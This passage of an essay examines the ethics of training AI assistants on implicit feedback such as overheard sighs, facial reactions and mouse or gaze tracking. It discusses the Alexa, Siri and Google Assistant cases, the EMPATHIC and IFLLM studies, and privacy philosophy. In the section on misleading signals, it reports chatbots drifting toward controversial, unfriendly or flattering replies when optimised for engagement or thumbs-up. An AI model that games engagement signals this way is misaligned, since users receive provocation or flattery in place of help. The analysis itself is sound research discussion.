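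The FTC alleged that until mid-2019, when a user asked Amazon to delete a recording, the company deleted the audio but kept the transcript and used it to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the user's screen, so it looked as if Amazon had deleted both. For about a year, some 30,000 employees had access to the recordings, and about half of them had no business reason for it. The FTC also argued that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a child's request.

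Amazon had defended keeping children's recordings partly as a way to improve speech recognition. Writing for himself and two other commissioners, Bedoya (2023) answered in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law." The FTC announced that Amazon had agreed to pay a civil penalty of 25 million dollars, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington entered the order that July in *United States v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2023). Amazon did not admit the allegations, and in a statement printed in Biometric Update's *US states closely watching federal rule changes on biometrics*, it denied breaking the law.

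The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to delete children's personal information from profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it. Once Amazon has processed a deletion, it may not use the deleted information to create or improve any "data product", a term that covers models and inferences as well as stored data. But Amazon may keep using any data product it made before the deletion, so a parent who has a child's voice recordings deleted cannot remove their effect on the current version of Alexa.

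The charges accused Amazon of breaking promises about deletion and access, and of keeping children's data too long. They did not settle whether Amazon needed separate permission to train on an adult's recordings.

### Accidental recordings and people nearby

Customers have sued Apple and Google, alleging that their voice assistants recorded people unprompted. According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025), the plaintiffs in the Apple case said that Siri recorded conversations without the spoken command or a button press, and that Apple passed some of the recordings to contractors, who listened to them to improve Siri. Apple settled for $95 million without acknowledging wrongdoing. People could claim up to $20 per device, for at most five devices.

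A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed an amended final approval of the $95 million settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) on 22 September 2025. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to explain publicly how people opt in to sharing new ones, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*.

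On 13 October 2026, a court gave final approval to Google's $68 million settlement over Google Assistant privacy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* that the plaintiffs alleged Google's devices could start recording without the wake word, in some cases to collect data for improving speech recognition. Google denies wrongdoing. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Those who bought a device can expect roughly $18 to $56, and those whose conversations a device recorded by mistake can expect about $2 to $10.

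Buyers of the speaker received more than people it overheard, probably because the buyers had a stronger case. In 2022 the court allowed buyers to sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition, but refused to certify a class of users whom the device had recorded through false accepts. Some of the other claims rested on wiretapping law, which people have also used against companies that record calls and meetings. Because both companies settled, neither case produced a ruling on whether they could lawfully train on accidental recordings.

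The Apple settlement also excluded bystanders who had never owned or bought a Siri device, even if Siri had recorded them. Privacy settings also leave bystanders out. OpenAI ties the choice to share audio to the user's account, so the user's guests, and anyone those guests are talking to on the phone, have no say in it.

Developers try to keep bystanders out of the conversation. In *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5*, Google describes training its system to disregard background speech. OpenAI warns that its live voice mode may respond when people are talking to each other. Even a system that disregards a bystander perfectly must first process her voice to work out that she is not talking to it. That may be harmless if the developer discards the sound at once, but a stored clip could contain the voices of everyone in the room.

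### One sigh, step by step

Contextual integrity is one way to distinguish these uses. The table uses Nissenbaum's five parameters to trace the man's sigh from the kitchen into a training run. It starts with his sister because the ordinary norms of a home allow her to hear the sigh.

| Step | Sender | Subject | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His sister hears it | The man | The man | His sister | A sound | Heard in passing |
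| The assistant notices it | The man | The man | The developer's software | A sound | Heard in passing |
| The developer records it | The man | The man | The developer's staff and contractors | A sound | Kept for later |
| Software labels it "dissatisfied" | The software | The man | The developer | A judgement of his mood | Kept for later |
| The developer trains on it | The developer | Hardly anyone | The model, then its other users | A number | Used to improve the product |

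When the assistant notices the sigh, only the recipient of the information changes. Under the theory, that is enough to create a presumption against the practice, since a home's norms were not made for software that listens. But the presumption is easy to overcome if the assistant uses the sigh to give the man a shorter answer, because he started the conversation to get an answer.

Recording changes the transmission principle and adds recipients. People relax at home partly because the sounds they make there disappear. A stored sigh can reach a contractor or a court, and keeping it doesn't help answer the question about the chicken. If the man has opted in, his consent provides a new transmission principle for his own voice.

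The label changes the type of information and who sends it. It may also be wrong, since the man may have sighed at something his sister said. European Union law restricts some systems that infer emotions from a voice, particularly at work and in schools.

Training changes almost every parameter of the information flow, but the person the information is about nearly disappears from it. If the man's sigh becomes one small negative number among millions, people will probably learn nothing about him from the finished model. Contextual integrity therefore gives strong reasons to worry about the recording and the label, but much weaker ones to worry about training itself. Someone who objects to training has to argue on other grounds, for example that the developer gave itself permission to use people's reactions without giving anyone else a say.

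### Whether a human listener would need permission

The man's sister also heard the sigh. She may have decided he was in a bad mood, remembered it, and kept her own news short. Like Goffman's hostess, she didn't need permission to do this.

People also learn from unintended signals in ways that closely resemble training. A teacher who sees blank faces in class explains fractions differently the next year, to children she has not met. A comedian drops the jokes that got only polite laughter and earns more. Both infer what people are thinking or feeling, remember it, profit from it and apply the lesson to strangers, all without asking. Few people would want them to stop. A teacher who ignored blank faces until a pupil complained would be a bad teacher, and shy pupils would suffer most. Anyone who objects to a developer learning from such signals therefore has to identify something the developer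 does that the teacher does not.

Retention is the obvious difference between an assistant that learns from a user's sigh and a teacher who learns from a pupil's face. The teacher cannot replay the face to her colleagues, and her memory of it soon fades. This is an objection to storing the sigh, not to learning from it. A developer could turn the sigh into a number, delete the audio, and still improve the assistant much as the teacher improves her lesson. If the assistant adapts only within the session and the developer discards the sound in seconds, the objection no longer applies. ChatGPT's live voice mode is still open to it, because OpenAI keeps the clip for 30 days even if nobody trains on it.

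The teacher sees thirty faces, while Amazon's engineers drew on millions of customers. That scale partly protects each customer, because one person's reaction hardly affects the result and would be hard to find in it. But a developer that pools reactions learns how people in general respond, which no teacher ever knew. If its software mistakes the breathing of people with asthma for sighs, it will make that mistake in every home. No single user can waive that concern, so public rules suit it better than a consent form. Most of the concern disappears when the assistant adapts only within a session, because nothing is pooled, though the developer still decides how the assistant treats everyone who sighs.

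The reply that visibility is one-sided is harder to answer. Pupils can see their teacher looking at them. The man can see that his sister heard him, and can tell her that he is only tired. But he cannot tell whether the assistant registered the sigh or how it interpreted it, so he cannot correct a mistake. In-session adaptation does not remove this problem, because he may notice that the answers have become shorter but cannot know why unless the assistant tells him.

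One objection to a voice assistant learning from a family's sighs in the kitchen is that the developer and its other customers benefit. Comedians also profit from watching their audiences, and teachers use what they learn from one class to help later pupils, but audiences and pupils have gone somewhere where watching them is part of someone's job. The assistant is more like a dinner guest who takes notes on when the family sighs and passes them to her employer, a maker of kitchen gadgets. Most hosts would not invite her again, even if the gadgets improved.

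This last objection holds only when the assistant's adaptation serves someone other than the person it is talking to, as it might on the support calls that Google wants to calm. A customer who is angry about a wrong bill may do better to stay angry until someone corrects it.

In-session adaptation neither helps nor harms the sister. A human visitor would also have overheard her call, but she would have seen the visitor and could have gone into another room.

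## Learning from facial reactions: the EMPATHIC experiment

The participants in EMPATHIC, a 2020 experiment, had agreed to let a camera record their faces, whereas bystanders near a smart speaker have often agreed to nothing. But nobody told the participants that software would learn from the recordings. Cui and colleagues, of the University of Texas at Austin and the engineering company Bosch, wanted to know whether a robot could improve by observing people who were not trying to teach it. They point out that people scowl at robot vacuum cleaners, and that the scowl contains information about how well the machine is doing.

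Other researchers had already trained software on facial expressions, but several had asked people to teach with their faces. As far as Cui and colleagues knew, theirs was the first system that tried to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react.

### From a face to a reward

A frown is hard to interpret without knowing what the person wanted. In the first stage, Cui and colleagues therefore used a task whose rewards they had set, and paid the people watching according to the software's score so that they would want it to do well. This let the researchers label each reaction with the reward that had caused it and train a neural network to predict the reward from the face. In the second stage, the software had no access to the rewards and used the network's predictions instead.

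The first task was a game called Robotaxi, in which a bus drove around a map of 64 squares. It earned 6 dollars for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 dollar for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three rounds each. They started with 12 dollars in poker chips, paid 4 to lease a taxi for each round, and exchanged whatever they had left for a gift card. Fourteen of them also watched a robot arm sort objects. They earned 2 dollars for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost 1 dollar for anything else it put there.

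Cui and colleagues designed the taxi to drive badly. It sometimes went to pick up passengers and sometimes headed for roadblocks or parked cars, and at every step it had a one-in-ten chance of choosing its goal again. They thought people would react more if the taxi seemed to have a plan and then abandoned it.

Existing software converted the videos into measurements of facial muscle and head movements. The network learned from these measurements to predict which of the three events had just happened. It received no information about the map or the taxi, so that developers could later use it for a different task.

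To learn from a new viewer, the software considers all six possible rankings of the three objects and updates the probability of each one after every event:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\, P(m)$$

Here $m$ is a ranking, $q$ is the event and $x$ is the viewer's reaction. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, the viewer frowns, and the network gives a probability of 0.6 to the worst reward, 0.3 to the middle one and 0.1 to the best. If all six rankings were equally likely before, the two that put roadblocks last now have a combined probability of 0.6, and the two that put them first have 0.1. The taxi then drives as if the most probable ranking were true, and the next reaction updates the probabilities again.

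### How much the faces revealed

Before relying on a network, Cui and five colleagues tried the task themselves. They watched the recordings beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and guessed how each object affected the viewer's earnings. They scored their guesses with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for random guessing. Their average score was 0.209 and the best was 0.569, equivalent to putting about 60 and 78 per cent of pairs of objects in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only the best scorer clearly beat chance, and one did worse than chance, so the faces did contain the information, but most of the six could not reliably find it.

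Smiles were especially misleading. They made up a large share of the reactions but did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval.

The trained network did better than chance on unseen rounds from the same seventeen people. Guessing would do that well only about once in 400 attempts. Two of the authors had marked nods, frowns and other gestures in the videos by hand to help train it. Without those labels, the network still beat chance, though less convincingly.

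Because of the pandemic, Cui and colleagues ran the live test informally, with ten friends in their own homes. The friends were unpaid and had not practised driving the taxi. In nine of the ten sessions the taxi earned more than one that drove at random, and in seven the software ended up giving the highest probability to rankings that led to the best driving. The researchers suspect that the lack of pay and practice made the results worse. But the friends may also have known what the project was about, so some of their reactions could have been deliberate.

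For the robot arm, Cui and colleagues averaged the network's scores for people's faces during each of eight fixed movements. Ranking the movements by these averages gave a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true order. The robot did not learn anything from the scores. Its task was new to the network, but the faces belonged to people whose reactions had trained it. The live test used new people on the old task. A deployed assistant would face new people and new tasks at once, which the experiment did not test.

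### What the participants knew

The participants consented to the study, and Cui and colleagues told them that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes". The researchers said nothing more about how they would use the reactions, to avoid deliberate feedback. They debriefed everyone at the end of the session, but do not report whether participants could then withdraw their recordings.

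Cui and colleagues also misled participants about the taxi. Each participant chose a vehicle before every round, but the choice changed only how the taxi looked. The researchers hoped the choice would make people care more about the result.

Psychologists have long distinguished between concealing something from participants and misinforming them. According to *Principle E*, Athabasca University's commentary on the ethical principles that American psychologists adopted in 1982, the dilemma with deception is that people might have refused to take part had they known the truth. By that test, the concealment in EMPATHIC mattered more than the misinformation, even though misinforming people usually seems worse. Hardly anyone would have refused because all the taxis drove alike, but someone might well have objected to their face being used to train software that reads other people's faces.

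Another team had gone further and used a cover story. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) asked eleven people to teach a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. The researchers told participants they were studying how effectively people could teach a robot. In fact, they had the robot make mistakes deliberately so they could study people's reactions. They hid this because they worried that participants who knew would behave differently. When asked afterwards, no participant had guessed the real purpose, though one with a background in psychology suspected a hidden motive. The researchers then gave everyone a form that explained it.

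By Beauchamp and Faden's standard, the participants in EMPATHIC authorised the recording but not the training. The harm was probably slight, because the sessions were short and the system was a research prototype. Training without authorisation would be harder to excuse in a product that millions of people use at home.

### Why telling people can destroy the signal

Suppose the researchers had told a participant in the consent form that the taxi would learn from facial reactions she did not mean to send. With 5 dollars at stake, she would then have good reason to scowl on purpose whenever it approached a parked car. Or she might keep a straight face because she dislikes being watched. Either way, the researchers would lose the natural reactions they wanted to study.

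Telling people does not always have this effect, because people can know about a signal without meaning to send it. They do not control their faces all the time, and someone who reads on Monday that an assistant learns from her expressions may have forgotten by Thursday. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Hayes and colleagues compared informed participants with uninformed ones, so their experiments do not show how much disclosure would have changed the reactions.

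There is some evidence that facial reactions can still be a useful training signal when people know they are on camera. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, recorded 28 people through their webcams as they looked at sketches by an AI model. The participants could see themselves on the screen, and the app's address included the words "facial feedback for AI", so they probably knew roughly what the recordings were for. The researchers used the reactions to train the model to produce sketches that would make people smile. When other users later compared sketches from the two versions, they chose the retrained model's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. The visible camera added noise because some people smiled at their own faces. Some also smiled at the idea of an AI that draws.

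Researchers also have a better reason for secrecy than companies do. A deliberate smile spoils the data in an experiment on whether software can learn from natural reactions. A company that only wants a better assistant can still use a deliberate smile, and may even prefer it, because the user means it as approval.

A company might still worry that people who know a system adapts to their reactions could deliberately mislead it. Cui and colleagues warn of this, noting that it might be dangerous for a robot that has to get through busy hospital corridors. The problem is real, but people can also give dishonest ratings, and companies still show them the rating buttons.

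### What research ethics allows

In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule covers research on people that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. EMPATHIC received federal money, including from the National Science Foundation. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) normally requires researchers to explain a study's purposes and procedures before anyone takes part. An ethics board can let them leave some of this out, or waive consent altogether, if the study meets five conditions.

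The Common Rule exempts some brief and harmless studies, such as having adults play an online game, if the participants agree in advance. If the researchers deceive them about the purpose, the exemption applies only if they agreed after being told that they would be unaware of the purpose or misled about it. This largely resolves the conflict between disclosure and natural reactions. A person who hears "we will explain the exact purpose afterwards" can refuse, and if she agrees, she still does not know which reactions matter. The phrase "for research purposes" is less helpful, because she cannot tell from it that the researchers are holding anything back.

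Psychologists' own rules focus more on what happens afterwards. A draft revision of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) keeps the main conditions of the existing code. Psychologists may deceive participants only if other methods cannot achieve the value of the research, and never when they can foresee physical pain or severe distress. They must explain the deception as soon as they have collected the data, if not before, and let participants withdraw their data. In such studies, they may also wait until the debriefing to ask for consent to a recording. The association was still working on the revision in August 2026, according to its convention listing *Ethics Committee Presents*.

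The first five conditions in the table come from the Common Rule, and the last comes from the psychologists' draft. The assistant is imaginary and learns from users' faces through a laptop camera without telling them.

| Condition | EMPATHIC | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is no greater than in daily life | Very likely | Depends on what the company stores and who can see it |
| The work is impracticable without the change to consent | Plausible, because the researchers wanted natural reactions | Doubtful, because the company can learn from informed users |
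| Any identifiable private data has to be identifiable | Plausible, because the authors studied the videos themselves | Doubtful, if the laptop can turn a reaction into a number |
| The change does not harm people's rights or welfare | Likely | Disputable, especially at home or at work |
| People learn more afterwards, where appropriate | Yes | Easy to arrange |
| People can withdraw their data after a deception | Not reported | Easy before training, very hard afterwards |

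The assistant does worst on necessity. A company could argue that informed users would react less naturally, but the Common Rule allows a change to informed consent only if the work would be impracticable without it, and slightly noisier data does not make the work impracticable.

It also matters who decides. Under the Common Rule, an ethics board must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and members with a conflicting interest cannot take part in a review. The board cannot waive consent for storing or reusing a person's identifiable data if she was asked for broad consent and refused. The Common Rule usually does not require a company without federal funding to submit its product to such a board, but if the company did so voluntarily, its claim that it needed secrecy would carry more weight.

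Debriefing is the easiest safeguard for a company to copy, but it works differently in a product because a user, unlike a study participant, keeps coming back after the explanation. She knows about the recording in every later session, so the company might as well have asked her at the start. For the first session, it could at least hold the data, explain what it recorded, and train only if she agrees. If it trains first and explains later, deleting the video will not undo the training.

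### Whether the learning is free

Cui and colleagues write that a robot could learn from reactions "at no cost to the human". Jaques and colleagues make a similar claim about human effort, and imagine a home assistant that learns from a user's frustrated tone not to repeat what it did. These claims are mostly right if "cost" means only the effort of giving feedback, since nobody has to stop and press a button. Cui and colleagues also use narrower wording when they discuss the benefits in more detail, "little to no additional teaching cost (time and effort)".

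Learning from facial reactions can burden people in other ways. A user has to put up with a mistake before she can frown at it, although that is also true of a thumbs-down. She bears the risk that someone will misuse the recording. If she knows about the camera, she may also feel that she has to watch her expression in her own home. Keeping the camera's purpose secret would spare her that discomfort, but it would also leave her unable to object.

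A system that learns from facial reactions can also misread them, and it would misread some people more than others. Hayes and colleagues observed one participant who frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away while the robot danced, then told it that it had done the dance correctly. Three others hardly reacted even when they noticed mistakes, while the most expressive participant reacted more than twice as often as the average. A system that learned from such a group would adapt mainly to its most expressive members. Cui and colleagues also warn that their method may work less well for people unlike those in the training data, who were 20 years old on average.

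The participants only had to watch, but someone at a laptop may be frowning at her own work. Cui and colleagues suggest also recording gaze, and later researchers did so, along with mouse movements.

The EMPATHIC paper's most serious warning is about use without consent. A company could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages, infer what they believe about sensitive subjects, and make the messages more persuasive. EMPATHIC's design would make this easier, because the network needs to see only a person's face, not what the person is watching. In the experiment, participants earned more when the taxi drove well, so software that learned from their faces would have been working towards something they wanted. A viewer of a political advertisement has no such assurance, because the campaign chooses the goal and uses her reactions to learn what persuades her.

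## Learning from mouse movements and gaze: the IFLLM dataset

A laptop camera can also estimate where someone is looking on the screen, and a web page can log mouse position without a camera. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether these records show which of two chatbot answers a person prefers. Their participants knew about the tracking, unlike those in EMPATHIC.

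### What the workers did and what they agreed to

Chang and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their dataset, IFLLM (short for "Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models"), contains 1,336 multi-turn questions from 59 workers. Each worker chose a topic, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds reading. For 695 of the questions, workers saw answers from two chatbots side by side and had to say which they preferred. For the rest, they saw only one answer.

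Before starting, the worker clicked eight buttons around the screen while looking at each one, to calibrate the software that estimated her gaze from the webcam image. The software then logged her gaze and mouse positions about every 0.1 seconds, along with which character of the answer she had reached.

An ethics board approved the study. The workers agreed to take part on a consent page that mentioned the camera, and their browsers separately requested permission to use it. Chang and colleagues kept no video. The study came closer than EMPATHIC to what Beauchamp and Faden call authorisation, because the workers knew which signals the software was collecting.

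The instructions also encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. Some of the mouse data therefore came from people doing as they were asked, which doesn't fit a title about secret leaks. Someone using a chatbot at home might not move the mouse while reading, but would still have to scroll through a long answer. Chang and colleagues think scrolling explains much of the mouse data's value, but they did not test workers who had never seen the instruction.

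### From reading time to a predicted preference

Chang and colleagues summarised each track as features, such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down she read. They gave these features, along with the lengths of the question and answers, to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. They trained the forest on four-fifths of the 695 comparisons, used it to predict the workers' choices in the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predictions for every comparison. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they liked and to read more of it.

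Models given only the text of the question and answers predicted the preferred answer about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The answers came from capable chatbots and the workers did not know the topics well, so few obvious mistakes were available to separate them. The forest reached 64 per cent.

That figure is probably a little too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features by training on all the data, including the comparisons they later used as tests. A forest that used every feature was right 61 per cent of the time. They also seem to have split the data by comparison rather than by worker, so the result is weak evidence of how well the forest would do with people who weren't in its training data.

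They then used the predictions to train eight small language models, each with one to four billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the other less so. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the models' answers from before and after this training on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the average gain.

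| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions per 1,000 | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 555 | 0.12 |
| Mouse | 627 | 0.35 |
| Gaze | 609 | 0.11 |
| Mouse and gaze | 642 | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | Not applicable | 0.11 |

Mouse data nearly tripled the gain, but the difference is less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Adding gaze data slightly improved the predictions but made the trained models worse, perhaps because webcam estimates of gaze are noisy. Gaze data was more useful for short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse.

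The last row doesn't establish that behaviour is a better training signal than what people say they prefer, because the comparison isn't fair. Chang and colleagues used a version of the training method that gives more weight to confident predictions, and the workers' choices came with no measure of confidence. The forest had also learned to interpret mouse movements from those same choices, so it could not have been trained without workers who gave explicit feedback.

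### What 64 per cent means for a group and for one person

In 1,000 comparisons, the random forest gets about 90 more right than a model that sees only the text, but it still gets about 360 wrong. How much the errors matter depends on whether the developer wants to know about people in general or about one person.

Suppose a share $p$ of users prefer answer A to answer B, and the software reads each user correctly with probability $a$. The share it records as preferring A is then

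$$q = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

If 60 per cent of users prefer A and the software is right 64.2 per cent of the time, it records 52.8 per cent as preferring A. That understates the preference, but with 10,000 users a gap of 2.8 points from an even split is far too large to be chance. A developer who knows the software's accuracy, $a$, can also solve the equation for the true share, $p$, and recover the 60 per cent. More data does not help if the errors are biased in one direction. If people with dyslexia spend longer on every answer, for example, the software may misread them however many it observes.

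No such averaging is possible for one person on one occasion. A guess that she preferred the left answer is wrong more than a third of the time, which is too often to justify treating her differently. But if the software tracked her over a long period and made 25 independent guesses about a stable taste, such as a liking for short answers, and each was right 64.2 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 93 per cent of the time. Her reading habits would probably make the guesses less independent. Still, a weak signal that a company keeps for months can support a fairly strong claim about a person.

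### How scarce feedback is

Developers want this kind of data mainly because so few people press the rating buttons. Chang and colleagues put the share at 1 to 3 per cent of users, citing *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on learning from dissatisfied users. Asking for ratings more often can annoy people. Search engines have long learned from clicks, but a chatbot's answer often contains nothing to click.

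Users rarely rate answers, but they also complain in the conversation itself. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the messages in 109 real conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, such as a request to label the y-axis of a plot. The user addresses such a message to the chatbot and expects it to respond, so she wants it to adapt during the conversation. Training on the message still needs a justification, but the developer doesn't have to observe anything she did not mean to send. Other companies learn from what users do with an answer, such as whether they keep or discard an edit in the coding tool Cursor.

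Liu and colleagues found that these complaints are hard to learn from. They collected messages in which users expressed dissatisfaction and had a stronger model rewrite the answers that had prompted them, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes only the original request. They then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. Showing the stronger model the complaint improved results in three of four tests on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, but worsened them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more demanding requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users had already said clearly what they wanted, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

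Praise was misleading for a different reason, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average and some users gave it after deliberately getting the chatbot to ignore its safety rules. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some that broke those rules.

Newer work is more encouraging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) built examples with known errors in the answers. Models given the user's feedback fixed the problem significantly more often than models without it, but language models acting as judges often preferred the uncorrected answer. Liu and colleagues relied on such a judge, so their results may understate how much the complaints helped. The same could be true of the gains Chang and colleagues measured, although in a small check on 30 questions, human raters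 also favoured the model trained with mouse and gaze data over the one trained on text alone.

This finding supports learning from complaints more than it supports tracking. Users can say in a complaint what needs fixing, but a mouse lingering on a paragraph doesn't show whether the paragraph was good, confusing or wrong.

### Signals that reward the wrong behaviour

Even an accurate signal can be a bad one to optimise. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using logs of people talking to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. They trained models to predict various signs that a user liked a reply, had BlenderBot produce 20 candidate replies, and chose the one with the highest predicted score.

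One sign was whether the user wrote back. Choosing replies this way raised the share of controversial ones from 17 to 24.5 per cent and of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent, presumably because people answer when someone provokes them. Human raters did not prefer these replies to the originals. When the researchers instead chose replies by signs of joy in the user's next message, controversial replies fell to 8.5 per cent and unfriendly ones to 6 per cent, and raters preferred the new replies. Pang and colleagues add that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that people want to discuss.

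Developers still run into this problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a chatbot in production, reports that models trained to predict whether a user would continue or press thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and seldom gave one for a useful clarifying question. The developers used these predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, so asking people openly does not remove the problem.

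Reading time could mislead in similar ways, because people also read slowly when an answer is muddled. Chang and colleagues did not see their models become long-winded, and those trained on mouse data gave shorter answers than before. But they trained only once, on data from workers who had no part in the result. A company that collected new data and retrained every week might see its models' answers drift towards whatever holds the reader's attention.

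### Why weak evidence weakens the justification

Anyone who defends tracking by its benefits has to show what it adds to what the developer could have learned without it. In Chang and colleagues' results, adding webcam data to mouse data raised accuracy from 62.7 to 64.2 per cent but reduced the gain from training. A developer who asked users to turn on a camera would therefore intrude on them more and get a worse model.

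The case for using mouse movements is stronger. For estimating an average, one perfectly accurate rating is as informative as about twelve guesses that are right 64.2 per cent of the time. If 2 users in 100 give a rating and the software can observe all 100, the observations are as informative as about eight ratings, four times as many as the users gave. Observations may also be more representative, since everyone has to scroll and the people who give ratings may be unusual.

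But this calculation assumes that every user sees two answers side by side, and most chatbot users see one. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict the score from 1 to 5 that a worker gave a single answer, the forest explained only about 5 per cent of the variation, partly because workers rarely changed their scores within a session. Even so, rating a single answer is closer to ordinary chatbot use, and there is very little evidence that tracking helps in that case.

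A log of someone's mouse movements and gaze shows which paragraphs she read twice. If she was reading about bankruptcy or miscarriage, that may reveal a good deal about her, even if the software cannot tell whether she liked the answer. A developer might fairly argue that inferences from such a weak signal are less intrusive because they are so often wrong, but that argument doesn't apply to the recording.

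### Whether a conclusion can wrong someone

Suppose a user has agreed to the tracking, and software infers from her slow, irregular reading that she has dyslexia. Philosophers disagree about whether the inference itself can violate her right to privacy, apart from how anyone collected the data or what they do with the result.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that it can. They begin with Samaritans Radar, an app that a British suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. The app searched the public tweets of people a user followed and alerted the user if someone seemed to be in distress. The people who wrote the tweets were neither told nor asked. The charity maintained that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but it withdrew the app after nine days of complaints.

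The charity's defence resembles the view of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that people waive their right to privacy over whatever they let others see, even by accident. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident, because waiving is deliberate. An accident can make some duties impossible to fulfil. If the neighbours are shouting, you cannot help hearing them, but you can still avoid listening closely or repeating what they said.

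Rumbold and Wilson extend this to inferences with the example of Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA to support medical research. She doesn't realise that an expert can tell from it that she has a rare disorder, which she wants to keep secret. A researcher infers the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her right to privacy, because she meant to publish her DNA and not her diagnosis. They accept that even Sherlock Holmes would infringe her right if he deliberately deduced the disorder from her stories at a party.

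They limit the duty to facts that the observer has reason to think the person wants to keep private, so he may infer Annabel's eye colour. The duty does not cover judgements of character, such as that she is wise or modest. Other considerations can also outweigh it, as when someone works out that his sister has lost her job and tells the family so they can help her.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view. Under his Inference Principle, someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. If Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, Tom may conclude that Smith's kidneys have failed, even if Smith did not know this followed. Each step was legitimate, so Mainz finds it hard to see where a violation could occur. He also finds it implausible that merely having a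 thought could violate someone's rights. He agrees here with Thomson, who thought nobody has a right that others not know a given fact.

His best argument against Rumbold and Wilson concerns Tim, who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. Tim's new neighbour owns one and loves to talk about it, but wants to keep his politics private. If inferring the neighbour's politics would infringe his right, and Tim knows he can't help doing so, then Tim seems to have some duty to avoid seeing the truck or hearing about it. That is absurd, which suggests that Rumbold and Wilson have asked too much of ordinary people.

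The disagreement matters less for most of what Chang and colleagues did. Few people would mind a chatbot's maker knowing that they preferred the left-hand answer, so even Rumbold and Wilson would probably not object to that inference. They accept the use of tweets to detect flu, but they would object to a diagnosis of dyslexia, as they would to the use of Radar to guess who was having suicidal thoughts.

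### How recording and training change the question

Tim's predicament arises only because he cannot help what he concludes. Software makes only the inferences its developer built or trained it to make, and the developer can leave one out without having to avoid the underlying information. A duty not to infer dyslexia from reading patterns is therefore far less demanding for a company than a similar duty would be for a neighbour. Unlike a thought, a label in a database can also be read, sold or acted on by other people years later. European Union law gives people some rights over such labels for related reasons.

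Mainz would answer that his principle does not depend on thoughts, and he applies it to a case in which Tim's computer draws the conclusion. But the principle protects only inferences from legitimately obtained data, and he accepts that much of the personal information behind real inferences may fail this test. He also suggests that Tom might have obtained the facts by deception if he had asked Smith for them knowing that Smith did not see what they would reveal and would object if he did. A company would be in much the same position if it asked to record mouse movements "to improve page layout" while planning to infer what users think or what conditions they have. On either view, the company has to explain, before it collects the data, what it intends to infer.

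Mainz's principle also does not determine whether a later use of the inference is wrong. His example is political advertising aimed at people whose views Facebook has inferred. Such targeting might be manipulative even if the inference violated nobody's privacy.

Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether analysing pooled data, as training does, violates anyone's right to privacy if nobody tries to identify the people in it. As with the sigh in the kitchen, training on a user's mouse movements need not tell anyone anything about her, so it is hard to see how that step alone violates her privacy.

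But training can also produce a tool for inferring things about other people. Chang and colleagues' forest was trained on data from workers who had agreed to the tracking, and a company could use a similar one on customers who had not. They warn that their research might encourage companies to track people's mouse movements or gaze without consent. Their method also requires new tracking in each round of training, because the forest works only on answers that somebody has read. A company that adopted the method would have to keep recording its own users, who would not be covered by the consent that 59 workers gave for a study.

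## Cursor's training on edits that users keep or discard

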